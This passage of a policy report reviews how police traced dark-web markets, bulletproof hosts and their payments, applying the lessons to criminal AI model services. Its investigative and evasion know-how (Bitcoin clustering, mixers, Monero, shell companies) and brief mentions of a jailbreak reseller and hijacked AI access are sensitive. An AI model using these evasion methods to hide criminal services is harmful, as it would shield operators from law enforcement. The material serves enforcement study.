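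Another theory is that an intelligence agency found the server and the FBI invented a cover story. Errata Security's *Reading the Silk Road configuration* (2014) argues for this, mostly from holes in the official account. The prosecution maintained that even hacking into the server without a warrant would have been lawful, because it was foreign property known to contain criminal evidence (filing quoted in emptywheel's *A Remarkable Date for the Virgin Birth of the Silk Road Investigation*, 2014). The trial judge never decided who was right. She declined to consider the technical arguments because Ulbricht had not claimed any personal privacy interest in the server (Forrest, *Opinion & Order*, 2014).

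The configuration file is strong evidence against a CAPTCHA leak on 11 June. It is weaker evidence about the first days of June, because this version dates from 6 or 7 June and the defence had no earlier one. Ulbricht's notes also record several leaks of his servers' addresses that spring. Some kind of leak therefore seems quite likely, even if Tarbell described it wrongly. No direct evidence supports the intelligence-agency theory.

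The investigation after the FBI got its copy of the Silk Road server is much less controversial, and more useful for anyone hunting a model service. A script on the server contained the address of a backup server, and code on that backup contained the address of a second one. The main server's logs also recorded constant requests from the front end. Machines that work together need each other's addresses, so investigators who find one can often find the rest. The front end of a model service likewise needs some route to the accelerators, though it may hold only the address of an intermediate machine.

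### AlphaBay: an old email

Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Bangkok, founded AlphaBay, which opened in 2014 and became much larger than Silk Road. In December 2014, the market's welcome email to new users included his personal Hotmail address in the header, the technical information at the top of an email. Early password-recovery emails also contained it. Investigators learned of this only in December 2016, according to a court filing quoted in The Daily Beast's *The Mistake That Brought Down AlphaBay, the Dark Web's Biggest Market*.

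Correcting the message did not remove the address from copies already in people's inboxes. The address led to a real person, who had also reused other names. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* lists the nickname Alpha02 and the company name EBX Technologies among the identifiers he used on AlphaBay and elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* names him as both "Alpha02" and "Admin".

An email address does not prove guilt, since somebody could have planted it. *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3* (2022), an excerpt in WIRED magazine from the book *Tracers in the Dark*, describes how the prosecutors tested the lead. They gathered bank, email and cryptocurrency records, and one of them drew a chart of the connections between Cazes and the online persona Alpha02. Every line led from Cazes to Alpha02, though some passed through several other accounts.

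Investigators also found that Cazes posted on a forum for pickup artists as "Rawmeo". He had paid for the subscription from his PayPal account. The forum showed when he was online, and in one thread he boasted that his laptop encrypted its whole disk whenever he closed the lid. The team therefore knew it had to seize the laptop while he was using it.

Investigators located AlphaBay's main server by a different method, which prosecutors would describe only as "advanced analysis". Tax investigators and Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had found a way to discover the IP address of a market's Bitcoin wallet. The blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin payments, contains no IP addresses. Chainalysis probably ran some of the computers that relay Bitcoin transactions and recorded the addresses that new transactions came from. Leaked documents later described how the company collected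 such addresses. The Block's *Chainalysis used an IP-scraping block explorer to aid law enforcement* reported on a related source, a website where people looked up Bitcoin transactions.

### Hansa: found, lost and found again

The search for Hansa, another large market, began with a tip. *AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (2017) reproduces a statement by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that the security company Bitdefender supplied a lead that went to the Dutch authorities in 2016. Bitdefender had spotted what appeared to be an older Hansa server in a Dutch data centre, outside Tor's protection, but has never explained how it did so.

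Dutch police wiretapped the machine before seizing it. They saw that the administrators connected to it from a second Dutch server, and that four more machines in Germany belonged to the same group. With German help, they then seized all six. The machines contained the market's source code, its transaction records and 17,000 messages between the two administrators. The two had sometimes used each other's full legal names, and one had given his home address.

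Police now knew whom to arrest, but the seizure had alarmed the administrators. A file on one server appeared to list the machines running the live market, but by the time police could act on it, the administrators had moved the market to other servers behind Tor. The Dutch wanted to take over Hansa and run it secretly, so they needed to find the live servers as well as arrest the men.

The search took more than six months. In April 2017, investigators went back to the seized messages and found a few mentions of Bitcoin payments. Chainalysis software linked the payments to BitPay, a company that lets people spend Bitcoin with ordinary businesses. BitPay's Dutch office had to comply with a Dutch subpoena, and its records showed that the administrators had rented servers from a hosting company in Lithuania. In KrebsOnSecurity (2017), the Dutch team leader, Petra Haandrikman, says that Lithuania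 willingly provided legal assistance when asked.

*Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) says instead that the two administrators revealed the Lithuanian location after their arrest. The payment story is more convincing, partly because Vu and colleagues tell it too. The Dutch also needed Lithuania's consent before the takeover, which began around the time of the arrests, so they probably knew the location before then.

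The Hansa case shows the risk of seizing the first server found. The raid gave police the administrators' names, but it also caused them to lose track of the live site for half a year. They found it again only because the administrators had paid a legitimate company in a country that cooperated.

### Attacks on the Tor network

None of the evidence that identified Ulbricht or Cazes required a weakness in Tor. Some other operations did exploit one, or may have.

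In November 2014, American and European police announced Operation Onymous, which took down hidden services including Silk Road 2.0, the successor to Silk Road. The total was first given as more than 400 services, but later counts came to only a few dozen distinct sites, because many had several addresses. Europol would not explain how police had found them all.

A known attack is one possible explanation. In July 2014 the Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the Tor software, announced that it had removed about 115 hostile relays, which had joined the network early that year and provided roughly 6% of its guard capacity. When one of them received a request to look up a hidden service, it encoded the service's name in a pattern of signals and sent it back along the chain of relays. If the first relay in the chain was also hostile, it could read the pattern and match the name to the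 user's IP address. The same method worked on the servers hosting hidden services when they published their contact lists.

A judge confirmed in 2016 that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had identified the IP address of Brian Farrell, a member of Silk Road 2.0's staff, during Tor research funded by the Defense Department. The government then obtained the information by subpoena. Investigators therefore used evidence from an attack on Tor in at least one case related to Operation Onymous, but this does not show that they found every site in the operation the same way.

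Silk Road 2.0 also had weaknesses unrelated to Tor. The Daily Dot reports that the FBI claimed to have had an undercover agent on the market's staff from the beginning. The market's servers were in Lithuania, where police helped the FBI copy them in May 2014. According to the FBI's complaint, the operator, Blake Benthall, had registered the servers to an email address containing his own name. An attack on Tor may have located the servers, but the registration record would have identified Benthall however they were found.

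In September 2024 the German public broadcaster NDR reported that federal police had used timing analysis to catch an administrator of Boystown, a site for sharing child sexual abuse material. Timing analysis compares when data passes two points in a network. If bursts of the same size repeatedly leave one point and reach the other a moment later, they probably belong to the same connection, even though encryption hides their content.

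The administrator used Ricochet, a chat program that runs a small hidden service on the user's own computer. Police watched relays over a long period and worked out which guard his program was using. They then obtained a court order requiring the telephone company Telefónica to identify the customers connecting to that guard.

The dispute is about how widely this method works. The Tor Project replied that the suspect had used an old version of Ricochet that lacked a later defence against this kind of attack, and complained that it had not seen the documents behind the report. The case is therefore good evidence that timing analysis can work against a well-chosen target with a cooperative telephone company nearby, but weak evidence that police can find any hidden service at will, particularly one abroad.

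### Services on the open internet

Many rogue services use ordinary websites because Tor is slow and puts off casual customers. This gives investigators more records to work with, most of which exist even if the operator makes no mistakes.

Investigators often start by buying from the service. Vu and colleagues describe how, before the booter takedowns of December 2022, police made test purchases to check that the sites really sold attacks, and researchers tested and ranked the working sites each week. On AlphaBay, undercover buyers bought drugs, a device for stealing card details and 46 fake driving licences. A purchase proves what a service sells and may also reveal a payment account or a support address.

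Domain records show which registrar sold a domain name and sometimes who bought it. Certificate records can link sites that look unrelated. A website needs a certificate to set up an encrypted connection, and the companies that issue certificates publish nearly all of them in public logs. One certificate that covers several domains suggests that the same person controls them.

Networks announce to one another which IP addresses they can reach, and public projects collect these announcements. Investigators can therefore look up which network announces a server's address and which larger networks carry its traffic. This identifies the companies they could ask for help, although a hosting firm may have leased the address to somebody else.

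If the site sits behind Cloudflare or a similar company, this map identifies only that company. Police then need the company's records, which are useful only if the customer gave some true information. Vu and colleagues mention a booter operator arrested in 2018 after an investigation of his Cloudflare service, which was linked to his Google account.

### What a model service gives away

A commercial model service has to advertise to get customers, and anyone who pays can ask it questions. Investigators can therefore collect as many answers as they like, and these contain a good deal of information about the model.

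Asking a model its name is unreliable, as the earlier case of Kriminal showed. Statistical methods work better. In *LLMmap* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese sent a service eight carefully chosen questions and compared the replies with those of known models. Their program distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. It was designed to work across different hidden instructions and settings, which matters because a rogue service usually adds its own instructions.

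Even ordinary answers can reveal which model wrote them. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025). It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal remained after another model rewrote or translated the text, so the classifier was not relying only on each model's favourite words.

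Those figures come from tests with a fixed list of candidates. A rogue service may run a model that isn't on any list, switch between several models, or retrain an open-weight model enough to change how it typically responds. Sophos had only low confidence that Luciferus was a version of Qwen, and identifications in real cases will often be just as uncertain.

When investigators suspect that a service is running a particular open-weight model, they can run their own copy and compare its answers with the service's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) applied this method to commercial services and found that 11 of 31 offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. The paper's best test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using around ten answers to each question. A difference does not prove that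 the service is running a different model, because the service may have compressed the weights to save memory.

Identifying the model can help investigators decide whom to approach next, but it does not locate the server, because copies of the same open-weight model in Rotterdam and Vladivostok can give the same answers. If the answers come from a closed model, its owner or a licensed cloud company is probably running it, unless somebody has stolen the weights. Investigators could put an unusual phrase in a question and ask the company to search its records for it, which should lead to the account the reseller is using. If the model is open-weight, its developer may never have seen the question, and investigators have to return to tracing the domain, the network, the payments and the people involved.

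### A small service by invitation

Finding a service is much harder if it has only 20 users who already know one another. It doesn't need advertisements or an online shop, so researchers may never hear of it. An investigator would need an invitation before buying a test account and collecting answers. The email that exposed AlphaBay's operator went to new members of a market open to the public, so a copy had far more chances to reach the police than it would have had with a private service.

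A smaller service also has fewer potential informants. If each user independently had a 1% chance of talking to the police in a given year, a service with 500 users would have a 99% chance of at least one informant, while a service with 20 would have about an 18% chance. Real users are not independent, and one arrest can lead several of them to inform at once.

A private service would still leave some traces, because somebody has to buy or rent the accelerators, pay for electricity and connect the machines to a network. Its users also leave traces when they commit other crimes. German authorities suspected Hansa's administrators because of a book-piracy site they also ran, in an investigation unrelated to their drug market. Police might also find a private model service by accident, while examining a suspect's laptop. They would have little control over when, which is a serious problem if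 the service is helping one of its few users plan an attack.

### The operators nobody caught

Court records cover only the operators whom police caught, so they leave out the services that survived. If police catch only careless operators, every trial will involve carelessness, whether careless operators make up nine-tenths of the trade or one-tenth. Silk Road and AlphaBay show that small mistakes can bring down large, famous services, but we can't infer from these cases what share of services make such mistakes.

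This bias is a little less severe because old mistakes can still come to light. Altoid's posts were more than two years old when Alford found them, and AlphaBay's welcome message was two years old when investigators learned of it. Some services that look careful today may already have made the mistake that will expose them. But a service can do a great deal of harm in two years. By the government's figures, Silk Road sold about $183 million of illegal drugs in roughly that time.

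The public record probably also makes operators look more careless, and investigators less technically capable, than they were. Prosecutors have good reason to rely in court on evidence such as a forum post and keep a technical method secret for the next case. AlphaBay's wallet technique became public through a leak, and Bitdefender's method is still unknown.

Accounts of successful investigations also leave out the clues that led nowhere. The altoid posts look obvious now because they led to Ulbricht, but the Maryland investigators also had reasons to suspect their two men. In a search for a model service, a matching writing style or accelerators registered to a suspicious-looking company could make an innocent person look just as guilty.

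## Can the payments be traced or cut off?

Investigators can follow a service's payments to a person or a machine, as Dutch police did when they found Hansa's servers again. Banks and payment companies can also reduce the service's income by refusing to handle its money. Payments may be easy to trace even when they are hard to cut off.

### The banks behind spam

The idea of cutting off an illegal online business's payments through its bank comes largely from research on spam email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They identified the sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, recorded who supplied each site's domain name and hosting, and then placed orders.

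A card payment passes from the customer's bank, through a network such as Visa, to the seller's bank, known as the acquiring bank. The researchers' payment records for 76 purchases included only 13 acquiring banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them, and one of the three, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%.

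Domain registration was fairly concentrated too, with one Russian registrar supplying almost 40% of the domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for less than a dollar and rent a new server on demand, while a new merchant account, which a seller needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange. In four more months of ordering, the researchers saw many sellers change banks, but only one new bank appeared.

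The 95% figure describes what spam advertised, which may differ from what people bought. The researchers also assumed that every site of the same brand used the same bank, and their repeat purchases mostly supported this. The study gave good reasons to expect that pressure on banks would work, but did not test whether it does.

### What happened when brand owners complained

In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on risky sellers, and brand owners began making undercover purchases and sending the evidence to the card networks, which could fine the acquiring bank. Stefan Savage, who worked on the spam study, told Krebs on Security (2012) that this approach "doesn't require a judge" or a police officer, because each purchase leaves a record of the merchant account that received the money.

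In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 25 sales networks for medicines and 15 for counterfeit software over two years. They attempted 676 orders, completed 429, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. With few exceptions, a merchant account stopped appearing within 30 days of a complaint.

| Next order after an account fell out of use | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
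|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints therefore forced many sellers to change banks, but sellers who drew a complaint were hardly more likely to stop taking orders. The two trades differed widely. Of the 16 software accounts that drew a complaint, 6 had no later successful order, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. Among medicine accounts, the share with no later successful order was lower for those that drew a complaint.

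Sixteen accounts is a small sample, but the software sellers' own messages support the result. One network told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for a new one. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software networks had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because one manufacturer pursued every network and complained again whenever a new account appeared. The complaints about medicines were much less thorough.

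A seller who found a new bank could still lose a lot of money. Banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and the seller could forfeit it. In many cases this came to more than $1 million.

The surviving sellers made undercover buying harder. Some telephoned new customers or asked for a scan of a driving licence or prescription. This also drove away real customers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of his orders still went through. Two software networks stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products, because nobody else had complained.

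Others disguised the payments. Early in the study, close to 90% of medicine sales carried the correct category code, but by the last two months nearly 70% carried a false code, such as the one for groceries. One software seller took payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Some tried PayPal or Bitcoin, with little success. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described illicit payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

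This kind of pressure also depends on whether the card networks are willing to act. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* called their relationship with companies accused of fraud "strikingly permissive". The counterfeit software trade collapsed because a wealthy brand owner kept complaining. An AI company would have a similar motive to pursue a reseller of its model, but it is less clear who would spend months pursuing a service that runs an open-weight model.

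### PayPal and the booters

Booters are a closer precedent for model services than pill shops are. For *Stress Testing the Booters*, researchers spent about six weeks from April 2014 monitoring how booters took payment, and selected 23 stable ones that relied on PayPal. They then reported the sites and their accounts to PayPal, which investigated, froze accounts and looked for more booters itself.

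The average PayPal account lasted nearly eight days before the reporting started and about three days afterward. The booters were unable to take PayPal 20% of the time before the campaign and 63% of the time during it. Seven of the 23 booters shut down. The operators of one defunct site blamed PayPal in a notice, saying they had been forced to pay for servers out of their own pockets.

The researchers had no comparison group of booters that PayPal left alone, so some of the seven might have closed anyway. They measured payments and closures rather than attacks, so they couldn't tell how much harm the campaign prevented.

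Most of the remaining booters started accepting Bitcoin. Some hid their web address from PayPal by sending customers through an intermediate page, and others revealed their PayPal account only to customers who contacted support. Many also kept opening new PayPal accounts after losing the money in old ones, which is good evidence that the alternatives brought in fewer customers. But that was in 2014, when few people had used Bitcoin. A similar campaign would probably hurt a criminal AI service less today, because many of its customers already pay in cryptocurrency.

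### Following bitcoin to a name

A service that switches to Bitcoin no longer has an account that PayPal can freeze, but every payment is recorded on a public ledger. The ledger shows transfers between addresses, which work like account numbers, but it contains no names. One person can create any number of addresses, so investigators first work out which ones have the same owner, a process called clustering.

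Suppose a service receives 0.3 bitcoin from one customer at address A and 0.5 from another at address B. The operator wants to pay a hosting company 0.7. Neither address holds enough, so the wallet software spends from both in one transaction. Each address has its own secret key, and the transaction needs both keys, so the same person almost certainly controls A and B. If the operator later spends from B and a third address, C, in one transaction, C joins the cluster, even though A and C never appeared in the same transaction.

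A second rule uses the change from a payment. Bitcoin users must spend in full each sum they have received, so an operator who puts in 0.8 bitcoin to pay the hosting company 0.7 gets 0.1 back as change, ignoring the fee. Wallet software often creates a new address, D, for this change. If the hosting company's address has appeared on the ledger before and D has not, D probably belongs to the operator.

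*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) applied both rules to the whole ledger and found the second, which identifies change addresses, much riskier. At first, about 13% of the supposed change addresses later received more money, which suggested they had been mislabelled. Allowing for payouts from gambling sites and waiting a week before labelling an address cut this to 0.17%. Even so, the remaining errors merged the exchange Mt. Gox, Silk Road and other unrelated services into one cluster of 1.6 million addresses, and the researchers had to add more exclusions.

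Researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services to find out who controlled the clusters of addresses. The transactions directly identified who controlled 1,070 addresses, and clustering extended those labels to more than 1.8 million. An investigator can do the same with a rogue model service by buying one subscription and recording where the payment goes.

Investigators usually have to get the operator's name from an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. When coins from the cluster arrive at an exchange, investigators can subpoena it to find out whose account received them. If the exchange checks its customers' identity, it may have a passport scan and a bank account on file. Tracing therefore works best when the operator cashes out at an exchange that keeps such records and has to comply with the subpoena.

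### Welcome to Video

Welcome to Video was a darknet site that sold videos of child sexual abuse from 2015 until March 2018. It gave each user a separate Bitcoin address, but according to American court filings, undercover agents paid the site and traced their coins to an exchange account in the name of Jong Woo Son, a South Korean. The account listed his telephone number and email address. The site's page code also exposed an IP address that led to his home. Korean police, working with American and British investigators, arrested Son and seized the server there.

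Investigators then traced the customers. According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), agents used an outside company to identify the cluster of addresses that the site controlled. They then subpoenaed Coinbase, a large American exchange, for details of every customer who had paid into it. One was Richard Gratkowski, who admitted using the site after agents searched his house and found a hard drive of illegal material. The court ruled that the agents had not needed a warrant to read the public ledger or obtain Coinbase's records.

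The site had received at least 420 bitcoin, worth about $370,000 when users paid. By October 2019, when the US Justice Department announced the case, police around the world had arrested 337 people and rescued at least 23 children from abuse by the site's users. Without payment records, investigators probably could not have identified so many customers of a hidden service.

Many Welcome to Video customers paid from exchange accounts in their own names, which made them unusually easy to trace. South Korea was also willing to raid the operator's home. A payment to the site was itself strong evidence of a crime, because the site sold nothing legal. But a payment to a rogue model service could come from a student who wanted help with an essay, so investigators would need further evidence before treating its customers as suspects.

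### Mixers and Monero

A mixer takes coins from many people and pays them back from the common pool, so outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. In one common design, the users all sign one joint transaction. This defeats the shared-spending rule, because addresses A and B may now belong to strangers. Tracing software has to recognise these transactions and leave them out, or it will link innocent people to criminals. A mixer protects its users less if few people use it, or if someone deposits an odd amount and withdraws the same amount an hour later.

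Monero, a separate cryptocurrency, automatically conceals every payment by hiding the amount, creating a new one-time address for the recipient, and mixing the true source of the money with decoys. Investigators cannot use its ledger to cluster addresses in the usual way, so they have to rely on other evidence, such as a seized laptop or the records of an exchange where somebody bought the Monero.

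Several large exchanges have stopped trading Monero, which makes it harder for casual customers to buy. A model service that accepted only Monero would probably lose many casual customers, as booters did when they couldn't accept PayPal. The few customers planning serious harm have more reason to make the effort to get it.

### Garantex, Grinex and A7

An operator can also cash out at an exchange that doesn't ask for names or won't share them. Garantex, a Russian exchange, was the best-known example. In March 2025, American officials working with German and Finnish police seized its domain and froze $26 million, according to *U.S. Blacklists Crypto Network Behind Ruble-Backed Stablecoin and Shuttered Exchange Garantex*.

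Within days, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were promoting a nearly identical exchange called Grinex. TRM Labs, a tracing company quoted in The Hacker News (2025), found that Grinex was registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, three months before the seizure. The US Treasury said that Garantex moved its customers' deposits to Grinex. Customers regained access to their funds through A7A5, a rouble stablecoin (a token designed to hold the currency's value). The US imposed sanctions on Grinex too in August 2025.

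The seizure gained only a few days, but the pressure that followed may have achieved more. More than $100 billion passed through the A7A5 token in its first year. By July 2026, its average daily volume had fallen 96% from the peak a year earlier, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic in 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026). The only exchange with substantial trading in the token was offline.

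Sanctions can't be credited with the whole fall. Russia's central bank, which opposes the use of cryptocurrency inside the country, tightened its control over card purchases of A7A5 in late 2025, and Grinex stopped accepting card top-ups the following April. America, Britain and the European Union had imposed sanctions on the token's network by then, but the figures don't separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of Russia's own rules.

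A7, the company behind the token, also moved money through agents, which are companies in third countries that use false trade documents to make the payments look like ordinary commerce. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reports that more than $17 billion passed through these agents between January 2025 and June 2026. At the start of October 2026, the US Treasury designated A7 a transnational criminal organisation and proposed banning certain transfers that involve the agents.

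Some of A7's transfers start as cash, which no public ledger records. At its peak, the network handled at least 58 metric tons of cash in a month, according to Meduza's *For Russia's sanctions-busting A7 payment service* (2026). A rogue model service earning a few thousand dollars a month could easily hide its income among flows that large.

American regulators have started to plan for replacements like Grinex. In October 2025 they issued a rule against Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that laundered money from online theft and fraud. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* describes a June 2026 proposal to extend the rule to another company, H-Pay, and "any successor entity". Officials would then not have to start again each time the name changed, though banks would still have to recognise the successor.

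FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency, has also proposed customer-identification rules under the GENIUS Act, America's stablecoin law. The rules could let investigators obtain more customers' names, but mostly from companies that already comply with American subpoenas. They may help less with A7A5, a stablecoin issued by a Kyrgyz company.

### Charging for AI answers

Complaints to Visa would achieve nothing against a service that takes only cryptocurrency. The jailbreak reseller Kriminal used NowPayments, a cryptocurrency checkout without identity checks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). NowPayments could close the account, but the operators could then find another processor or publish their own Bitcoin address. Tracing is more promising, since an investigator could buy a $12.99 subscription and follow the payment.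 But if the processor pools its clients' money, the investigator may be able to trace the payment only as far as the pool, and would then need the processor's records.

SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* reports that Silver, the marketplace for hijacked AI access, accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. A test purchase should therefore reveal a PayPal account, which PayPal could freeze along with any money in it. Going by the booters' experience, Silver would open another account within days, but would lose some customers whenever PayPal was unavailable. It could still take payments in cryptocurrency during that time.

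Criminal services that run their own payment systems can still have their money traced and frozen. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes a service that let criminals hide behind other people's internet connections. Its administrators were also suspected of running the platform through which customers paid anonymously in cryptocurrency. About 124,000 customers had paid more than €5 million, or roughly €40 each. Europol helped trace the money, and American authorities froze about €3.5 million in March 2026. Police took down 24 servers in the same operation, so the case doesn't show whether freezing the money alone would have stopped the service.

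### When customers' money doesn't matter

Losing fees does less damage to a service that doesn't pay for its own inference. Suppose, with invented figures, that two services each take in $10,000 a month. One spends $8,000 a month renting accelerators, and the other uses stolen accounts and spends $1,000. If pressure on payments drives away half of each service's customers, the first loses $3,000 a month and will probably have to close or shrink, while the second still makes a monthly profit of $4,000.

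Payment pressure is therefore most useful against self-hosted services that need to make a profit, which no AI company can cut off. It is much less useful against thieves, because their victims pay the largest bill.

A free service has no fees to cut off, and an investigator can't make a test purchase from it, but somebody still has to cover its costs. Kriminal's paying customers presumably subsidised its free plan, so losing them might have ended that plan too. A service funded by a wealthy sympathiser wouldn't depend on paying customers, so authorities would have to find the sympathiser and freeze the money.

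State funding is harder still to cut off. A government can provide machines and electricity directly, and can run the service at a loss for as long as the service is useful to it. It can also help build new payment channels. The Insider reports that the Russian state-owned bank Promsvyazbank created the payments company A7 with the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor. Sanctions can raise the price such a government pays for foreign equipment, but cutting off customers' subscription payments would make little difference.

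### The operator's own bills

An operator's spending may be easier to trace than its customers' payments. A thousand customers might each send $15 from a different wallet, while the operator makes one payment of $12,000 to rent accelerators. The rental company knows which machines the money paid for, and may have a contract and a record of who logged in to manage them. Even a free service may leave records like these.

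Kriminal's operators bought credit from several suppliers, each of which would have its own payment records for them. Those records may not identify an operator who used a stolen card, a shell company or one of the middlemen who fund AI accounts in exchange for cryptocurrency. But an operator who pays several suppliers has more chances to make a revealing mistake, such as using a personal card once.

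Investigators have far fewer leads when the operator bought the accelerators outright. The payment may be years old, the seller may be in a country that won't share its records, and the chips may have changed hands since. Electricity is then likely to be the largest regular bill, and the local power company may be the only one that knows who pays it.

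## What happens when a bulletproof host is raided, sanctioned or disconnected?

An operator who does not own a data centre has to rent space or machines from a company that can switch them off. Bulletproof hosts promise to keep their customers online when somebody complains. Authorities and network companies have disconnected some of these hosts, raided others and imposed sanctions on their owners. One disconnection cut spam by more than half, but only for a few months. Hosts have mostly responded to sanctions by changing their names. Authorities have seized machines and customer records in raids, but this has not always stopped the traffic.

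### How the business works

A hosting firm needs a building, machines, IP addresses, a connection to larger networks and a system for managing customers. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of malicious internet addresses, notes that one company may own all of these or several companies may supply them. Splitting them among companies suits a criminal host, because the company that holds the addresses may own no machines and the company that rents the racks may never deal with a customer.

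In Europe, a registry called RIPE NCC records who holds each block of IP addresses, and the holder can lease or transfer the block. A host under pressure can therefore set up a shell company, transfer its addresses to it, and carry on with the same machines and customers.

Hosts with Russian owners or customers often keep their machines in the Netherlands, in ordinary data centres that also house the machines of lawful businesses. The country has excellent internet connections to the rest of Europe, and European websites are less likely to block a visitor with a Dutch IP address than one with a Russian address. In one count, Spamhaus found 1,595 botnet command servers in the Netherlands and 471 in Russia. The count does not show who ran them, but the servers in the Netherlands are within reach of the Dutch police.

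### What MaxiDed's records showed

In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica, and arrested two men. The police gave researchers more than seven years of the company's internal records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses those records to describe how the business worked.

MaxiDed had no network or address blocks of its own. It ran a website on which 14 outside merchants offered servers, and it kept 20% of each sale. Customers did not know the merchants existed. Most merchants copied offers from the public shops of ordinary hosting companies, raised the price, and bought a server only after a customer had paid. Many listings stated which kinds of abuse the merchant would allow, such as counterfeit pharmacies or scanning the internet for weak machines.

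No particular hosting company seems to have been essential to MaxiDed's merchants. Their servers came from 394 companies, and although fifteen of these housed half of the servers that MaxiDed sold for abusive purposes, the merchants had hundreds of alternatives. The two largest merchants had only five of the fifteen in common.

Those two merchants were a better target because they offered 89% of the packages that allowed abuse and made about 70% of the sales. But outsiders had almost no way to identify them. In public registration records for a sample of servers, only 24% of the entries showed that the hosting company had passed the address to anyone else, and none named MaxiDed. The merchants could also move to another marketplace after MaxiDed closed.

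The business was much less profitable than its reputation suggested. A typical dedicated server cost $146 a month if the seller allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. Customers bought only about a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse, so merchants had to compete on price. Over seven years, MaxiDed made a profit of about $280,000 on revenue of $3.4 million, before wages and office costs. It lost money in 2017 and 2018.

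Noroozian and colleagues suggest that even a small rise in costs could make such a host unsustainable. That is plausible for a host that has to support itself, but MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that distributed child sexual abuse material, on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile made about $4.4 million and left MaxiDed with nearly $400,000 in unpaid bills. Owners in this position might keep a loss-making host open because it supplies their more profitable business.

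MaxiDed also passed the risk of a takedown to its customers, who paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company switched off their server. Customers with the riskiest uses typically rented for only a month at a time, and lost a median of six days when the hosting company closed a server early. Even in the worst-affected category, hosting companies closed only 23% of servers before the lease ended.

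### Disconnection: McColo

McColo was an older kind of host that ran its own network. Its servers were in California and, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, its management was in Moscow. It housed the command servers of six major botnets, and complaints to the company had achieved nothing. Its two upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, withdrew their services on 11 November 2008 after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*).

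Spam fell immediately, but reported drops ranged from 5% to 90%, largely because some organisations measured spam after their filters had removed most of it. Spamhaus, which counted every attempted delivery, saw a fall of about 60%.

McColo briefly got back online on 15 November, four days after it was disconnected, when a bandwidth reseller connected it to the network of Telia, a European carrier. The botnets began sending spam again, but Telia cancelled the connection within hours. Keeping McColo offline depended on each new carrier also refusing to connect it.

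McColo's customers had more success in recovering. On 8 December 2008, a security company announced that the Mega-D botnet was again sending spam in large volumes, according to Dark Reading's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown* (2008). By the second half of March 2009, total spam had returned to its level before the shutdown, according to Google figures in Helen Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009).

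Spam recovered unevenly after McColo was disconnected. In *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009) examined mail logs from several organisations. At one research network, spam had almost recovered by April 2009, but at a company in Tokyo it was still about half its earlier peak more than four months after the shutdown. Srizbi, the largest botnet McColo had housed, sent the Tokyo company 7.5 million spam messages in April 2008 and fewer than 250,000 in March 2009. Other botnets had replaced part of that traffic. The disconnection therefore did lasting damage to one major customer, even though the spam trade as a whole recovered.

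Some of the effect arose because the hijacked computers looked for their instructions at McColo's addresses, so the gangs had to infect new machines that would look elsewhere. A model service would not have this weakness, because if it lost its host, it could point its domain name at a new server and customers would reach it through the same web address.

Disconnecting a host can also hinder investigators. Spamhaus assumed that McColo's sudden closure would derail any police investigations of its customers. No one had seized the servers, and some of the criminals were already moving their command servers to hosts in Russia.

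MaxiDed had no network of its own, so police could not have disconnected it in the same way, but some newer hosts do run their own networks. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* identified more than a dozen suspicious hosts, some under sanctions, that reached the internet through one German company, aurologic. If aurologic refused to carry them, they would all have to rely on other carriers, though McColo's return after four days suggests that some would find one quickly.

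### Raids: CyberBunker, CrazyRDP and Limburg

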